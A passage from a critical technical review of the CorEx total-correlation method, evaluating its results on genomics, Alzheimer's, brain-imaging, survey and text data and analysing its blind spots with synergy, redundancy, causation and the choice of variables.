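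If two subtypes differ in the activity of many genes, those genes will also be dependent across all patients, even if they are independent within each subtype. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (Kerby, White and Moon, 2024) studied such mixtures in artificial data. It combined two clusters of 1,000 samples each, with different dependencies in each cluster, and measured the distance between the learned groups and the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match. When the clusters were well separated, fitting all the data together gave distances of 0.41 for linear CorEx and 0.47 for Bio CorEx. Splitting the data into clusters first reduced these to 0.15 and 0.16. Splitting hardly helped when the clusters had the same average values, because an algorithm could not tell them apart. Kerby and colleagues are also independent of the method's authors. They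 did not test tumours, but their result suggests that latents fitted to a mixed group of patients may misdescribe the patients in any one subtype.

Dawood and colleagues also looked at survival. Among the original patients, 25 of the 200 latents were associated with death from breast cancer, but only 3 with death from any cause. In one of the other collections, 136 latents were associated with death from any cause. When so many latents are associated with survival, we can learn little from the association about what any one of them means.

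The study mainly aimed to predict the latents from tumour microscope images, which hospitals already make routinely. Dawood and colleagues trained a neural network that predicted some latents well. For a typical patient, though, the full set of 200 predicted values only moderately resembled the true set, with a median cosine similarity of 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match. In an independent collection, the median was 0.42.

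A simple classifier that used only the predicted latents could identify tumours with oestrogen receptors. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.88 for patients from the original collection and 0.85 for those from an independent one. For TP53 mutations, the AUCs were 0.82 and 0.76. This is the strongest evidence from tumours that CorEx latents remain informative for new patients and even for a different kind of measurement. But the main comparisons were between image networks, so the study doesn't show that CorEx groups genes better than another method would. Dawood and colleagues also caution that they have not confirmed the proposed pathways and drug interactions by studying the proteins themselves.

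### Estimating the mix of cells in a tissue

*STED* (Liao and Zhao, 2026), which again did not involve CorEx's developers, compares CorEx directly with other methods. A measurement on a whole piece of tissue averages over many cell types, and STED estimates how much of each type the tissue contains. It learns from separate data on single cells, treating each cell as a document and each gene as a word. The user can choose between three topic models: CorEx; latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method for text; and BERTopic, which uses a large neural network trained on cells.

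Liao and Zhao tested STED on artificial tissue samples, which they made by pooling single cells so that they knew the true proportion of each cell type. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and true proportions when STED was given no information about which genes mark which cell types.

| Data | CorEx | LDA | BERTopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human blood cells, main types | 0.984 | 0.944 | 0.928 |
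| Human blood cells, finer types | 0.968 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Human small intestine | 0.928 | 0.781 | 0.923 |
| Mouse brain | 0.913 | 0.900 | not reported |

CorEx came first each time, though its lead over BERTopic on the intestine data and over LDA on the mouse brain data was negligible. It was also more stable than LDA when the single-cell data came from a different measuring technology. Supplying known marker genes made little difference to CorEx, so it evidently found most of the relevant structure without them.

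These are best-case scores, because Liao and Zhao chose the number of topics that gave each method its highest correlation with the truth. They also report that STED fails badly without a topic model, with a correlation of −0.72 on blood cells. That baseline is worse than guessing, so beating it proves little. The scores also don't show that each topic has a clear meaning. STED learns which topics go with which cell types from cells that people have already labelled, so a topic can be useful here even if its meaning is unclear.

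### Blood tests and brain scans in Alzheimer's disease

According to Ver Steeg's 2017 review, early uses in brain imaging recovered well-known relationships along with plausible new ones that improved prediction. *Uncovering Biologically Coherent Peripheral Signatures of Health and Risk for Alzheimer’s Disease* (Riedel, Daianu and colleagues, 2018), a later and larger study that Ver Steeg and Galstyan co-authored, covers 829 older people, of whom 231 were cognitively normal at the start, 397 had mild cognitive impairment and 201 had Alzheimer's disease. Riedel and colleagues fitted 25 latents to more than 200 measures, mostly blood proteins, and another 25 to measures of brain structure from MRI scans.

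Many of the groups made sense. One latent combined the classic signs of Alzheimer's disease, namely the risk gene APOE4 and levels of amyloid and tau in spinal fluid. It predicted brain shrinkage over the following year better than any other blood measure or latent. Another latent combined the amygdala, hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, neighbouring regions that the disease damages early.

Other groups were surprising, such as one that put the ratio of two fat-carrying proteins with immune markers instead of with similar proteins. Riedel and colleagues then found earlier research connecting the immune system with fat metabolism. That may be the right explanation, but researchers can find a plausible story for many groups after the fact. Some of the most useful single measures, including the hormones cortisol and leptin, belonged to none of the latents. A measure that shares little with the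 others adds little total correlation, however well it predicts disease.

Riedel and colleagues trained classifiers on 70% of the people and tested them on the rest. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy, in percent, with blood and brain data combined.

| Task | Original measures | Latents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal people who stay stable, or people who progress to Alzheimer's | 84.9 | 87.4 | 88.2 |
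| Impaired people who stay stable, or people who progress to Alzheimer's | 68.4 | 73.7 | 71.9 |
| Anyone with Alzheimer's at any point, or anyone without | 76.6 | 82.4 | 81.2 |

The latents appear to help, but the differences amount to 3 to 14 people in test groups of roughly 115 to 245. The results also vary a lot between runs. On the first task, the original blood measures alone scored 89.1%, 90.8% and 97.5% in three analyses, and the blood latents alone scored 82.4% and 89.9%. On the second task, always guessing that a person will progress would be about 61% accurate, so even the best result is modest.

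Riedel and colleagues emphasise AUC, which reached 96% on the second task with the original measures. That figure cannot come from the same predictions as the 68.4% accuracy, because the reported error rates for the two classes would limit the AUC to about 90%. Riedel and colleagues also fitted the latents to all 829 participants before separating out the test group, so the test group's measurements, though not their diagnoses, helped to shape the latents.

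### Brain activity

Ver Steeg also co-wrote *Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation*, which applies CorEx to functional MRI, a scan that tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In recordings from one resting person, CorEx grouped regions with their counterparts on the other side of the brain, such as the left and right thalamus. In a much larger set of scans from healthy people, covering 116 regions, the latents mostly grouped regions that lie close together. For example, the parts of the cerebellum formed one group, and the frontal lobes formed another with strong links to the temporal lobes.

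These groups match anatomy, but the same doubt applies to them as to the chromosomal groups. Neighbouring regions may work together, or their signals may be similar partly because they are close to each other. The study does not distinguish between the two explanations.

It also compares 62 cannabis users with 64 non-users, all from a study of adults who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as children. The users' hierarchy had fewer connections overall, with changes in regions involved in movement and decision-making, and the researchers propose such differences as a possible marker of brain disorders. The evidence is too weak to support this, because they averaged the signals within each group before fitting, so they compared only two hierarchies and could not measure how much individuals vary. Averaging also removes much of the signal, since different people's brain activity doesn't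 rise and fall in step at rest. On a scale where 1 means that the two groupings match completely, the agreement was 0.85 with a spread of 0.23, which is consistent with no difference.

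## Results in questionnaires and text

Groups of survey statements or words are easier to judge than groups of genes, because any reader can tell whether the members belong together. Questionnaires and text also come with labels, since the designers of a questionnaire know which trait each statement should measure, and message boards sort posts by subject.

### The Big Five survey

Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran CorEx on about ten thousand people's ratings of fifty statements from a personality survey, without specifying which trait each statement measures. They found that it sorted the statements into five groups that exactly matched the designers' traits: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. ICA came closest among the standard methods they tried, but none reproduced the grouping exactly, even though they set the number of clusters to five for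 those methods and left CorEx to determine it.

The questionnaire is an easy case for the CorEx objective. Psychologists wrote several statements for each trait so that the answers would overlap, and explained total correlation rewards information that many variables repeat. They also meant each statement to measure a single trait, which fits the 2014 rule that each variable has one latent. The questionnaire had about 200 respondents per statement, whereas the ovarian cancer study had far fewer tumours than genes.

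Some of the other methods may have failed because questionnaires like this one usually include reversed statements, such as "I don't talk a lot", which extraverts reject. Mutual information ignores the direction of a relation, but a method that compares the ratings directly, as k-means does, puts a statement and its opposite far apart. Flipping the ratings of reversed statements first would have made the comparison fairer.

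The result shows only that people answered the statements in the pattern the questionnaire's designers intended, which doesn't establish that extraversion exists. Each latent had two values, so it split respondents into two groups on a trait that psychologists score on a scale. Ver Steeg and Galstyan didn't report whether the split agreed with those scores or predicted people's behaviour.

### Twenty Newsgroups

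Ordinary text is a harder test because nobody designs it to be redundant. The Twenty Newsgroups collection contains 18,846 posts from twenty message boards on subjects such as hockey, cryptography and Middle Eastern politics. Ver Steeg and Galstyan tried to strip out headers, footers and quoted replies, which often reveal the board, and kept the ten thousand most frequent words. They recorded whether each word appeared in a post and, for the thousand most common words, also whether it appeared more often than average.

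The researchers first fitted 100 latents to get 100 large groups of words, then ran CorEx again within each group. This gave 326 latents in the first layer. The three layers above it had 50, 10 and 1 latents.

Most of the first-layer latents were on in only about 1% of posts. Ver Steeg and Galstyan compared them with the boards, with broader categories such as computing, and with the names of the posts' authors. They reported each latent's precision, which is the share of posts with a given label among those where the latent is on. A latent unrelated to the boards would have a precision of about 5% for any one of them.

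The best latents did far better. One was on in exactly the posts that contained images encoded as text, which are full of odd short strings. Another picked out sales of comic books and was on only in posts from the for-sale board, not in discussions of comics elsewhere. A third picked out, with almost perfect precision, the long arguments about Armenia and Turkey that made up a fifth of the discussion on the Middle East board. The cryptography latent had a precision of 90% and was on in 55% of the cryptography board's posts. All these latents ranked in the top twenty by a normalised version of the CorEx score, so in this collection a high score was a useful guide to which latents were worth reading.

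Legibility requires a label that predicts when a latent is off as well as when it is on, so high precision is not enough. Suppose a reader labels the last of these latents "posts from the cryptography board". When the latent is on, the label is right nine times in ten. But the latent is off in 45% of that board's posts, where the label predicts that it is on. Ver Steeg and Galstyan expected this, because most latents covered sub-topics of a board. A legible latent would then need a narrower label, which someone would have to write down and test on new posts. Ver Steeg and Galstyan had no new posts, because they had combined the collection's usual training and test sets.

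The higher layers joined related sub-topics into broader subjects. They also contained clusters of function words, such as "he", "his" and "him". The published diagrams look sensible, but they show only the latents with the strongest links to their parents, so the rest of the hierarchy may make less sense.

### Latents that detected authors by their signatures

Three more latents perfectly matched labels that were authors' names. Each was on in the posts of one frequent contributor (G. Banks, D. Medin or B. Beauchaine) and stayed off when other people merely mentioned that contributor's name.

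The cause was a fault in the preprocessing. The program that removed footers looked for a single line at the end of a post, set apart by a blank line or dashes. Many signatures had a different layout, so they stayed in the data. Gordon Banks, for example, always included a quotation that begins "Skepticism is the chastity of the intellect". The words of a long quotation like this appeared together in post after post by the same person, and CorEx gave the copied text a latent because it was highly redundant.

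Ver Steeg and Galstyan count these latents among those that "perfectly captured known structure in the data". They match the authors' names, but "posts by Banks" and "posts with Banks's quotation" fit this collection equally well. The two labels would no longer pick out the same posts if Banks changed the signature or someone else copied it. The latent would then follow the quotation, because it depends only on the words. A reader who knew only that the latent matched the author perfectly would misinterpret it, and no score on this collection would reveal the mistake. As with the neighbouring genes in the tumour study, finding the real explanation took outside knowledge, in this case from looking at the posts.

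### A faster version for text

The CorEx program for text, which Ryan Gallagher and colleagues describe in *Anchored Correlation Explanation*, saves time by avoiding a separate calculation for each word that a document doesn't contain. It records only whether each word is present. It calculates the label for an empty document once, then corrects it for the words in each real document. For a post with 100 different words from a vocabulary of 20,000, it makes 100 corrections instead of calculating 20,000 terms. This program was orders of magnitude faster than the earlier CorEx program and about as fast as a standard program for LDA.

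LDA assumes that each document mixes several topics and that each topic is a probability distribution over words. CorEx doesn't assume a model of how documents are written. However, its fast version counts a word that appears fifty times the same as a word that appears once, which matters most in long documents, and allows each word to belong to only one topic.

Gallagher and colleagues compared CorEx with LDA on 18,943 articles about disaster relief, 1,237 hospital discharge summaries and the Twenty Newsgroups collection, averaging 30 runs of each model. Classifiers identified document labels at least as well with CorEx topics as with LDA topics. When the researchers grouped documents by their most probable topic, the CorEx clusters were more homogeneous, nearly twice as much so on the disaster articles. CorEx also had higher coherence, an automatic measure of how well a topic's words go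 together, on two of the three collections, while LDA scored higher on the discharge summaries.

Many of the topics are easy to recognise, but a topic's rank is not a reliable guide to its clarity. In the disaster articles, the topic that explained the most dependence starts with "drought, farmers, harvest, crop, livestock", while the last of the fifty, which starts with "voluntary, basic needs, rehabilitation phase", is much vaguer. In the hospital notes, however, the top topic starts with "use, drug, complication, allergy, sodium, infection", which could describe almost any patient. It may reflect the standard wording of discharge summaries more than any medical condition.

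### Anchor words

Topics like that one may be no help to a doctor who wants to find patients with a rare disease. Anchoring lets the user tie chosen words to a topic. The update formula normally raises each word's ratio to a weight between 0 and 1, but Gallagher and colleagues fix an anchored word's weight at β, which is 1 or more. If a word's presence doubles a topic's probability before rescaling, anchoring the word with β = 5 multiplies the probability by 2⁵ = 32 instead.

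An earlier workshop paper by Reing, Kale and colleagues (2016), *Toward Interpretable Topic Discovery via Anchored Correlation Explanation*, writes the same idea as an objective:

maximise TC(X;Y) + β Σ I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ)

The sum covers only the word-topic pairs that the user has anchored. This resembles the information bottleneck, with the anchor words as the labels.

In the earlier example of three noisy coins, anchoring the first coin with a weight of 2 raises the score of the majority vote from 0.69 to 1.25, but it raises the score of a latent that just copies the first coin from 0.64 to 1.64. The copy now scores higher than the majority vote, and its score is more than twice the coins' total correlation of 0.73 bits, so the score no longer measures explained dependence. In text, a topic usually has many other words to balance the anchor, but a strong enough anchor would still turn the topic into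 a detector for one word.

Reing and colleagues tested anchoring on the hospital notes, which experts had labelled for obesity and 15 related conditions. Without anchors, CorEx put the word "obesity" in a topic made up of absent symptoms, such as "not fever" and "not chill". The table shows how well the relevant topics identified patients with two of the conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

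| Anchors | AUC for obesity | AUC for obstructive sleep apnea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.686 |
| The name of each disease | 0.762 | 0.546 |
| The same, plus "sleep apnea" | 0.757 | 0.826 |

The first round of anchors improved the result for obesity but worsened it for sleep apnea. Obesity is a major risk factor for sleep apnea, so the two often appear together in the notes, and the objective favours a single topic for both. The model had put the term "sleep apnea" in the obesity topic. Anchoring the term to the other topic fixed the problem, but Reing and colleagues could do this only because they already knew that the two conditions are distinct. Someone looking for unfamiliar concepts would not know which latents to separate.

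Across all conditions, the anchored topics averaged an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for naive Bayes, a simple classifier trained on the labels. That is impressive for a method guided by only a few words, though the best entries in the original competition scored far higher on another measure. On the Christianity board of Twenty Newsgroups, naive Bayes did much better than the anchored topic.

Gallagher and colleagues ran larger tests and chose the anchors automatically, taking the five words that had the most mutual information with each label. Some of these words were only accidentally associated with their label. One of the anchors for "drought" was "taliban", presumably because many of the articles were about drought in Afghanistan.

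Anchoring improved the match between topics and labels, but this is less surprising because the anchor words were chosen using the labels. A fairer comparison is with two versions of LDA that received the same words. One restricts chosen words to certain topics, and the other uses rules about which words must or must not share a topic. Anchored CorEx matched the labels about as well as these methods or better, but its topics were less coherent than either method's on the disaster articles.

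Anchoring a single topic mostly helped subjects that CorEx had underrepresented. In the hospital notes, it raised the F1 score by about 0.1 on average and by up to 0.3 for some diseases. The F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. In the disaster articles, anchoring improved results for some types of disaster and worsened them for others.

A user can also anchor one word to several topics to see the different contexts in which people use it. Gallagher and colleagues did this with 869,091 tweets about the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after removing duplicate retweets so that CorEx would not build topics around copied messages. Of the five topics anchored to "riot", one was about looted and burning shops, and another was about riot gear, tear gas and rubber bullets. The method suits this task because the researcher wants ideas to investigate and can check each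 one by reading the tweets.

### Whether people understand the topics

Neither of these studies of anchoring asked readers what the topics meant. Gallagher and colleagues used a coherence score called UMass, which measures how often a topic's top words appear in the same documents. They cited earlier evidence that it correlates with human judgment. But CorEx itself groups words that tend to appear in the same documents, so a high score may show only that CorEx fit the data well.

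Word-intrusion tests use people's judgments to check whether a topic makes sense. A participant sees a few of the topic's top words mixed with one word from elsewhere, such as "team, game, orbit, season, player", and has to find the intruder. "Orbit" stands out here because the other words belong together, but participants can only guess when a topic's words have no clear connection.

In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) gave such tests to philosophy students, using topics from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. They compared the students' results for six topic models, not including CorEx, with coherence scores for the same topics. Top2Vec, which groups documents using embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning), had the highest coherence, at 0.72 to 0.80. Yet students found the intruder in only 69% of its topics, the worst result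 of the six, though well above the 20% expected from guessing. BERTopic, which also uses embeddings, had a coherence of 0.52 to 0.62, but students found its intruders 90% of the time.

The difficulty of the tests doesn't explain this reversal. Intruders are harder to spot when they are close in meaning to the other words, but Top2Vec's intruders were, if anything, relatively easy. But the uncertainty for individual models was large, and specialised academic writing may be unusual. According to Prouteau and colleagues, earlier research on news and Wikipedia found a moderate correlation between coherence and intrusion results, though later work found the correlation inconsistent.

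Different coherence measures can also rank the same topic models differently. *Evaluating BERTopic on Open-Ended Data* (2025) compared topic models on more than 24,000 Belgian Dutch texts about daily life. LDA scored higher than BERTopic on one coherence measure (0.54 to 0.34) but lower on three others.

*Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) argues that word intrusion oversimplifies interpretation because it ignores how readers behave and what experience they bring to a topic. Word intrusion also tests only a topic's top words, so a person might see that "orbit" doesn't belong with "team" and "season" and still be unable to say which documents the topic covers.

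*ProxAnn* (2025) comes closer to testing the kind of legibility that a world model needs. People infer a category from a topic and then judge how well other documents fit it, and the study compares their judgments with the probabilities that the model gives the same documents. MALLET, a twenty-year-old program for LDA, agreed with people best, followed by a neural topic model that uses embeddings and then BERTopic. For several BERTopic topics the correlation was negative, meaning that the documents the model ranked highly tended to be the ones people thought fitted worse. BERTopic was the worst of the three models at matching documents to what people took its topics to mean, although in the other study it was the best of six at producing lists of words that make sense. The two studies also used different texts, which may explain part of the contrast. Neither study included CorEx.

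### Related words and similar words

People have judged topics from anchored CorEx in at least two studies, both by developers of competing methods. In *Discriminative Topic Mining via Category-Name Guided Text Embedding* (2019), annotators marked words that didn't belong to a category. CorEx's topic for "canada" was full of words about sport. In *Seed-Guided Topic Discovery with Out-of-Vocabulary Seeds* (2022), its topic for types of hepatitis contained only medical terms general enough to suit any of the medical categories. These are selected examples, but both show that words that often appear near a concept's name may not describe it.

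Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, distinguish related words from similar ones, which helps explain such errors. "Dog" and "bone" are related because they play different parts in the same scene, while "dog" and "wolf" are similar because they are the same kind of thing. They trained a program to score word pairs on both qualities and applied it to 17 topic models, which again did not include CorEx. Models based on which words occur together leaned towards relatedness. Models based on embeddings varied widely, and some leaned towards similarity.

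CorEx learns from words that occur together, so it probably leans towards relatedness as well. Xiao and colleagues found that models that lean this way were better at finding documents on the same subject, but worse at recognising that two synonyms should lead to the same documents. A model of the world needs to represent kinds of things as well as subjects of conversation. The CorEx topic "team, game, season, player, league" is easy to name, yet it combines groups of people, events, periods of time and individuals. It could help a reader find posts about sport, but it wouldn't separate a player from a team.

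### Comparisons with newer topic methods

*LITA* (Chang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) compares anchored CorEx with newer methods on 7,532 posts from Twenty Newsgroups. The paper's method, also called LITA, clusters documents by their embeddings and uses a language model to reassign the doubtful ones. PromptTopic uses a language model to label every document. The table gives the results for 28 topics. Coherence here measures how much more often a topic's words occur together than chance predicts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The match between topics and boards ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect correspondence).

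| Method | Coherence | Match to the boards |
|---|---|---|
| LITA | 0.304 | 0.637 |
| PromptTopic | 0.254 | 0.633 |
| BERTopic | 0.259 | 0.482 |
| SeededLDA, a version of LDA guided by chosen words | −0.109 | 0.454 |
| LDA | 0.231 | 0.245 |
| Anchored CorEx | 0.250 | 0.222 |

CorEx was nearly as coherent as BERTopic and PromptTopic but matched the boards far less well. SeededLDA was the least coherent but matched the boards twice as well as CorEx. Evidently, a topic's words can go together even if the topic doesn't divide documents in a way people would recognise.

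The test may be somewhat unfair to CorEx, because it assumes that each post has one subject, whereas CorEx can assign a post any number of topics, including none. Chang and colleagues also left most of the older methods on their default settings, and this old public collection may have been in the language model's training data. However, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the gap may now be wider. *TopicGPT* (2023) found a similar gap with another method based on a language model. CorEx, SeededLDA and a guided version of BERTopic all performed much worse than that method, although CorEx did better than SeededLDA on legislative bills when there were more than 100 topics.

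Language models can also describe a topic in words, such as "Trade: focuses on the exchange of goods", so the reader doesn't have to guess its meaning from a list of words. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) compared LDA with several of these methods in a user study. The language models' topics were easier to read, but on specialised collections they were often too generic to teach people much about the documents. Human help improved the topics but took extra work.

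Another approach builds topics from a language model's internal features instead of from words. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) extracts these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The resulting topics were at least as stable as word-based ones, but word-based topics were sometimes more coherent. Readers also need a description of each feature to interpret a topic, so an error in a description would distort the topic's apparent meaning.

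## Dependence the objective misses and dependence it overvalues

Some of the failures described so far came from small samples, faulty preprocessing or a search that got stuck. Others come from what explained total correlation measures and from the fixed list of variables the user supplies, so they would remain even if CorEx had unlimited data and always found the best possible latents.

### Exclusive-or

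If we toss two fair coins and set a third to heads exactly when the first two differ (a relation called exclusive-or), four patterns are equally likely: three tails, or two heads and one tail in any of three arrangements. As in the earlier table of three coins, the total correlation is 1 bit although every pair is independent. All of this dependence is therefore synergy, which is information that several variables carry jointly and none carries alone.

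A deterministic two-valued latent divides the four patterns into two groups. If each group has two patterns, the latent is always a copy of one coin. It carries 1 bit about that coin, nothing about either of the other two, and 1 bit about all three together, so its score is 0.

The alternative is to separate one pattern from the other three. Let Y record whether all three coins show tails, which happens a quarter of the time. Y then carries 0.811 bits about the three coins together, the entropy of a one-in-four event. If Y is "yes", no coin is uncertain. If Y is "no", each coin shows heads in two of the three remaining patterns, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. So for each coin

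H(Xᵢ|Y) = ¾ × 0.918 = 0.689, and I(Xᵢ;Y) = 1 − 0.689 = 0.311

and the score is 3 × 0.311 − 0.811 ≈ 0.12 bits. Separating any of the other patterns gives the same result. Randomness helps a little, as it did with the noisy coins.

| Latent | Number of values | Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) | I(X;Y) | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one coin | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Whether all three show tails | 2 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
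| The same, but missing 15% of the cases | 2 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Copy of two coins | 4 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

None of these latents represents the rule. The rule always holds, so a latent for it would never change and would carry no information. If instead the rule held half the time and its opposite held otherwise, all eight patterns would be equally likely and the total correlation would be zero, so CorEx would have nothing to explain. The three coins together would still determine which rule was in force, but a latent that recorded this would score −1.

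CorEx penalises synergy by design. Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues (2017), in *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization*, describe a measure from neuroscience called whole-minus-sum synergy, which is the information that a set of variables carries jointly about a target, minus the sum of what each carries alone. If the target is the latent, this is the CorEx score with its sign reversed. Dai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *HRIL*, prove that with any shared factor held fixed, learning the value of a purely synergistic factor raises the total correlation of the data by as much information as the factor carries about the data. A purely synergistic latent therefore gets the lowest score possible for the information it contains.

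Synergy can matter in practice. Dai and colleagues give the example of a film whose genre becomes clear only from the plot summary and the poster together. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports that several families of language models process information synergistically in their middle layers and mostly redundantly near the input and output, a pattern absent in untrained networks. Reinforcement learning also improved the models more when it adjusted the synergistic regions rather than the redundant ones, though ordinary supervised training showed no such difference.

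*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) adds that synergistic information collapses when researchers disrupt selected components, while redundant information degrades gradually. A method that looks for redundancy may therefore miss the most dependence in the middle of a language model. However, these studies measure dependence among a model's components, so they don't show that any particular concept is synergistic.

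### Detecting and representing synergy

One inexpensive check is to ask whether synergy or redundancy dominates. *Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022) points out that measuring the exact amount of synergy is an open problem, usually approached through partial information decomposition. *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) settles for the balance between them, which it calls O-information. This is total correlation minus dual total correlation, where

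DTC(X) = H(X) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the other variables)

Three identical coins have a total correlation of 2 and a dual total correlation of 1, so their O-information is +1 and redundancy dominates. The exclusive-or coins have a total correlation of 1 and a dual total correlation of 2, so their O-information is −1 and synergy dominates.

*Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) warns that an O-information near zero is ambiguous, because synergy and redundancy can cancel. If we put the three identical coins and the three exclusive-or coins in one table, the O-information is 0 although the total correlation is 3 bits. Checking small groups separately would reveal both, but 300 variables contain about 4.5 million groups of three. Software such as *THOI* (2025) speeds up the calculation by processing many groups at once, but the results only show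 where synergy occurs and don't provide a latent to represent it.

Another remedy is to merge variables. If we treat the first two exclusive-or coins as one variable with four values, that variable determines the third coin. The total correlation is still 1 bit, but now a two-valued latent that copies the third coin explains all of it. However, it is hard to know which variables to merge. With 300 variables there are 44,850 possible pairs, and a rule that involves ten variables would need larger blocks. The number of values a block can take grows exponentially with the number of variables in it.

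Versions of CorEx that allow overlap can also explain the full bit with two latents, one copying the first coin and the other the second. The third coin then depends on both latents. But because the latents just copy the data, a reader who looked only at them would miss the rule, which is in the probabilities that connect them to the third coin.

Dai and colleagues try to capture synergy in contrastive learning. They prove that if a representation keeps only what it needs to match pairs of data types, such as image and text, it discards synergy among three or more. Their method multiplies the numbers that represent each type in every combination across types. With 512 numbers for each of three types, that makes 134 million products, so they first compress each representation with a random projection. A penalty then prevents a single interaction from dominating. They acknowledge that this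 penalty only makes it possible to represent synergy, and that the model has to learn it through a separate training objective. The method improved on earlier ones, especially on tasks that depended on synergy, but it doesn't produce latents that people can name.

### Redundancy without importance

CorEx also gives high scores to things that nobody may care about. If each of n variables determines Y by itself, the first term of the score is nH(Y) and the second is H(Y), so the latent scores

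TC(X;Y) = (n − 1)H(Y)

Suppose twenty words from a standard disclaimer always occur together, in 1% of posts. Their shared latent has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, but it scores 19 × 0.081 ≈ 1.5 bits. Now suppose half of all posts report a fault in a machine, and exactly two words distinguish them from the rest. The latent for that distinction scores only 1 bit. Authors' signatures in the newsgroups and neighbouring genes in the tumours got latents in the same way as the disclaimer, because several variables repeated the same information.

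Duplicating a variable's column in the table would make that variable more prominent. Rare events, by contrast, get too little weight. For an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would take 89 perfect detectors to score higher than two fair coins that always match. These scores are calculated from the true probabilities, so more data wouldn't change them.

Redundancy is still a good place to start. Ver Steeg and Galstyan call the patterns that CorEx finds "low-hanging fruit" and argue that an intelligent system should be able to learn robust, general patterns without being told what is important. Redundant information is also easier to recover when some entries are missing, as in the DNA data.

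*Natural Abstractions* sets out a physical argument from Wentworth's programme. Most interactions are local and noisy, so most details fade quickly with distance, and information that turns up in many places must have travelled there almost intact. A cat's position and direction predictably affect a mouse fleeing from it, but the movement of each of the cat's hairs does not, so the mouse can ignore the hairs. Redundancy is therefore some evidence that information will be useful to many observers.

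But Wentworth's hypothesis that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information does not imply that every such function is natural. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates this with a rotating gear. Any small patch of the gear reveals the gear's rotation speed and temperature, so it also reveals any combination of the two. The speed plus three times the temperature, for example, is just as redundant as either quantity but means nothing to an engineer.

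Users can remove duplicates, but they have to recognise them first, and repetition is sometimes meaningful. They can also divide the score by n − 1, which gives the disclaimer 0.08 and the fault report 1. This removes the reward for repetition, but a one-in-a-thousand reactor failure then scores only 0.01, however many instruments detect it. Anchoring lets users specify what matters to them, but it can't help with a danger that nobody thought to anchor.

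### Latents that are not causes

Ver Steeg and Galstyan look for common causes, but variables can be dependent without a separate cause that influences all of them.

Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and writes down the result, Ben copies Ann's note, and Cal copies Ben's. Each copy is wrong 10% of the time. Ann's note and Ben's share 0.53 bits, and so do Ben's and Cal's. Ann's note tells us nothing more about Cal's once we know Ben's, so the total correlation of the three notes is 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.06 bits. A latent equal to Ben's note scores

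0.53 + 1 + 0.53 − 1 = 1.06 bits

so it explains everything. It even meets Ver Steeg's condition for reversing the arrows, yet Ben's note did not cause Ann's, and no hidden variable produced all three.

The two interpretations predict different results from an intervention. Suppose that before Cal copies Ben's note, we replace it with one that reads "heads". If a hidden variable had produced all three notes, Cal's would still read "heads" half the time. In the real chain, it reads "heads" 90% of the time.

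Checking whether repeated fits agree would not reveal the error. By Kruskal's condition, which also applied to the three noisy coins, no other two-valued latent explains all the dependence here. With enough data, each fit should therefore recover Ben's note, and a reader might take their agreement as evidence of a hidden cause.

Users can check whether a latent duplicates an observed variable, as it does here. But if the data set records Ben's note incorrectly 10% of the time, the three columns have the same probabilities as the three noisy coins. The latent then represents what Ben actually wrote, which is hidden. It is a cause of Cal's note but an effect of Ann's, and users can't tell from the columns alone that it isn't a cause of both.

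Dependence can also come from the way the sample was selected. Suppose two symptoms are independent and each affects half of a town's residents, and the hospital admits everyone with at least one of them. A third of its patients have both symptoms, a third have only the first and a third have only the second. A patient without the first symptom must have the second, so the symptoms share 0.25 bits of information in the hospital's records. A latent that copies either symptom explains all of this dependence. The hospital's admission rule created the pattern, though the latent might look like a division into two types of patient.

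Experiments are the most reliable way to answer causal questions. They may be slow, expensive or unethical in medicine, but they are easier inside an AI system, where researchers can change a component and run the model again. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* supports its observations with such interventions. These experiments show what a component does inside the model, but not what causes what in the world. Knowing the order of events can rule out some directions of influence, but not a hidden cause. To correct for selection, researchers need data about those who were left out or a reliable account of the rule that decided who was included.

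### How the world is cut into variables

Total correlation depends on which variables we choose to describe a system. *Natural Abstractions* makes this a central objection to current definitions of natural abstractions. Its example is two particles that are always on the same side of some point, so that the position of one gives information about the position of the other. But we could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles, and the redundancy can then disappear.

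Suppose the two positions are jointly Gaussian with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. Their total correlation is about 1.2 bits. The average position and the difference between the positions contain the same information, since each pair can be calculated from the other, but the total correlation between the average and the difference is zero. CorEx would therefore find a latent in a table of positions but none in a table of averages and differences.

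Merging or copying variables has a similar effect. With three copies of one fair coin flip, merging two of them into one variable lowers the total correlation from 2 bits to 1, and adding a fourth copy raises it to 3. The critics accept that there may often be one intuitively right choice of variables, but they call this speculative and say no good theory exists for finding those variables.

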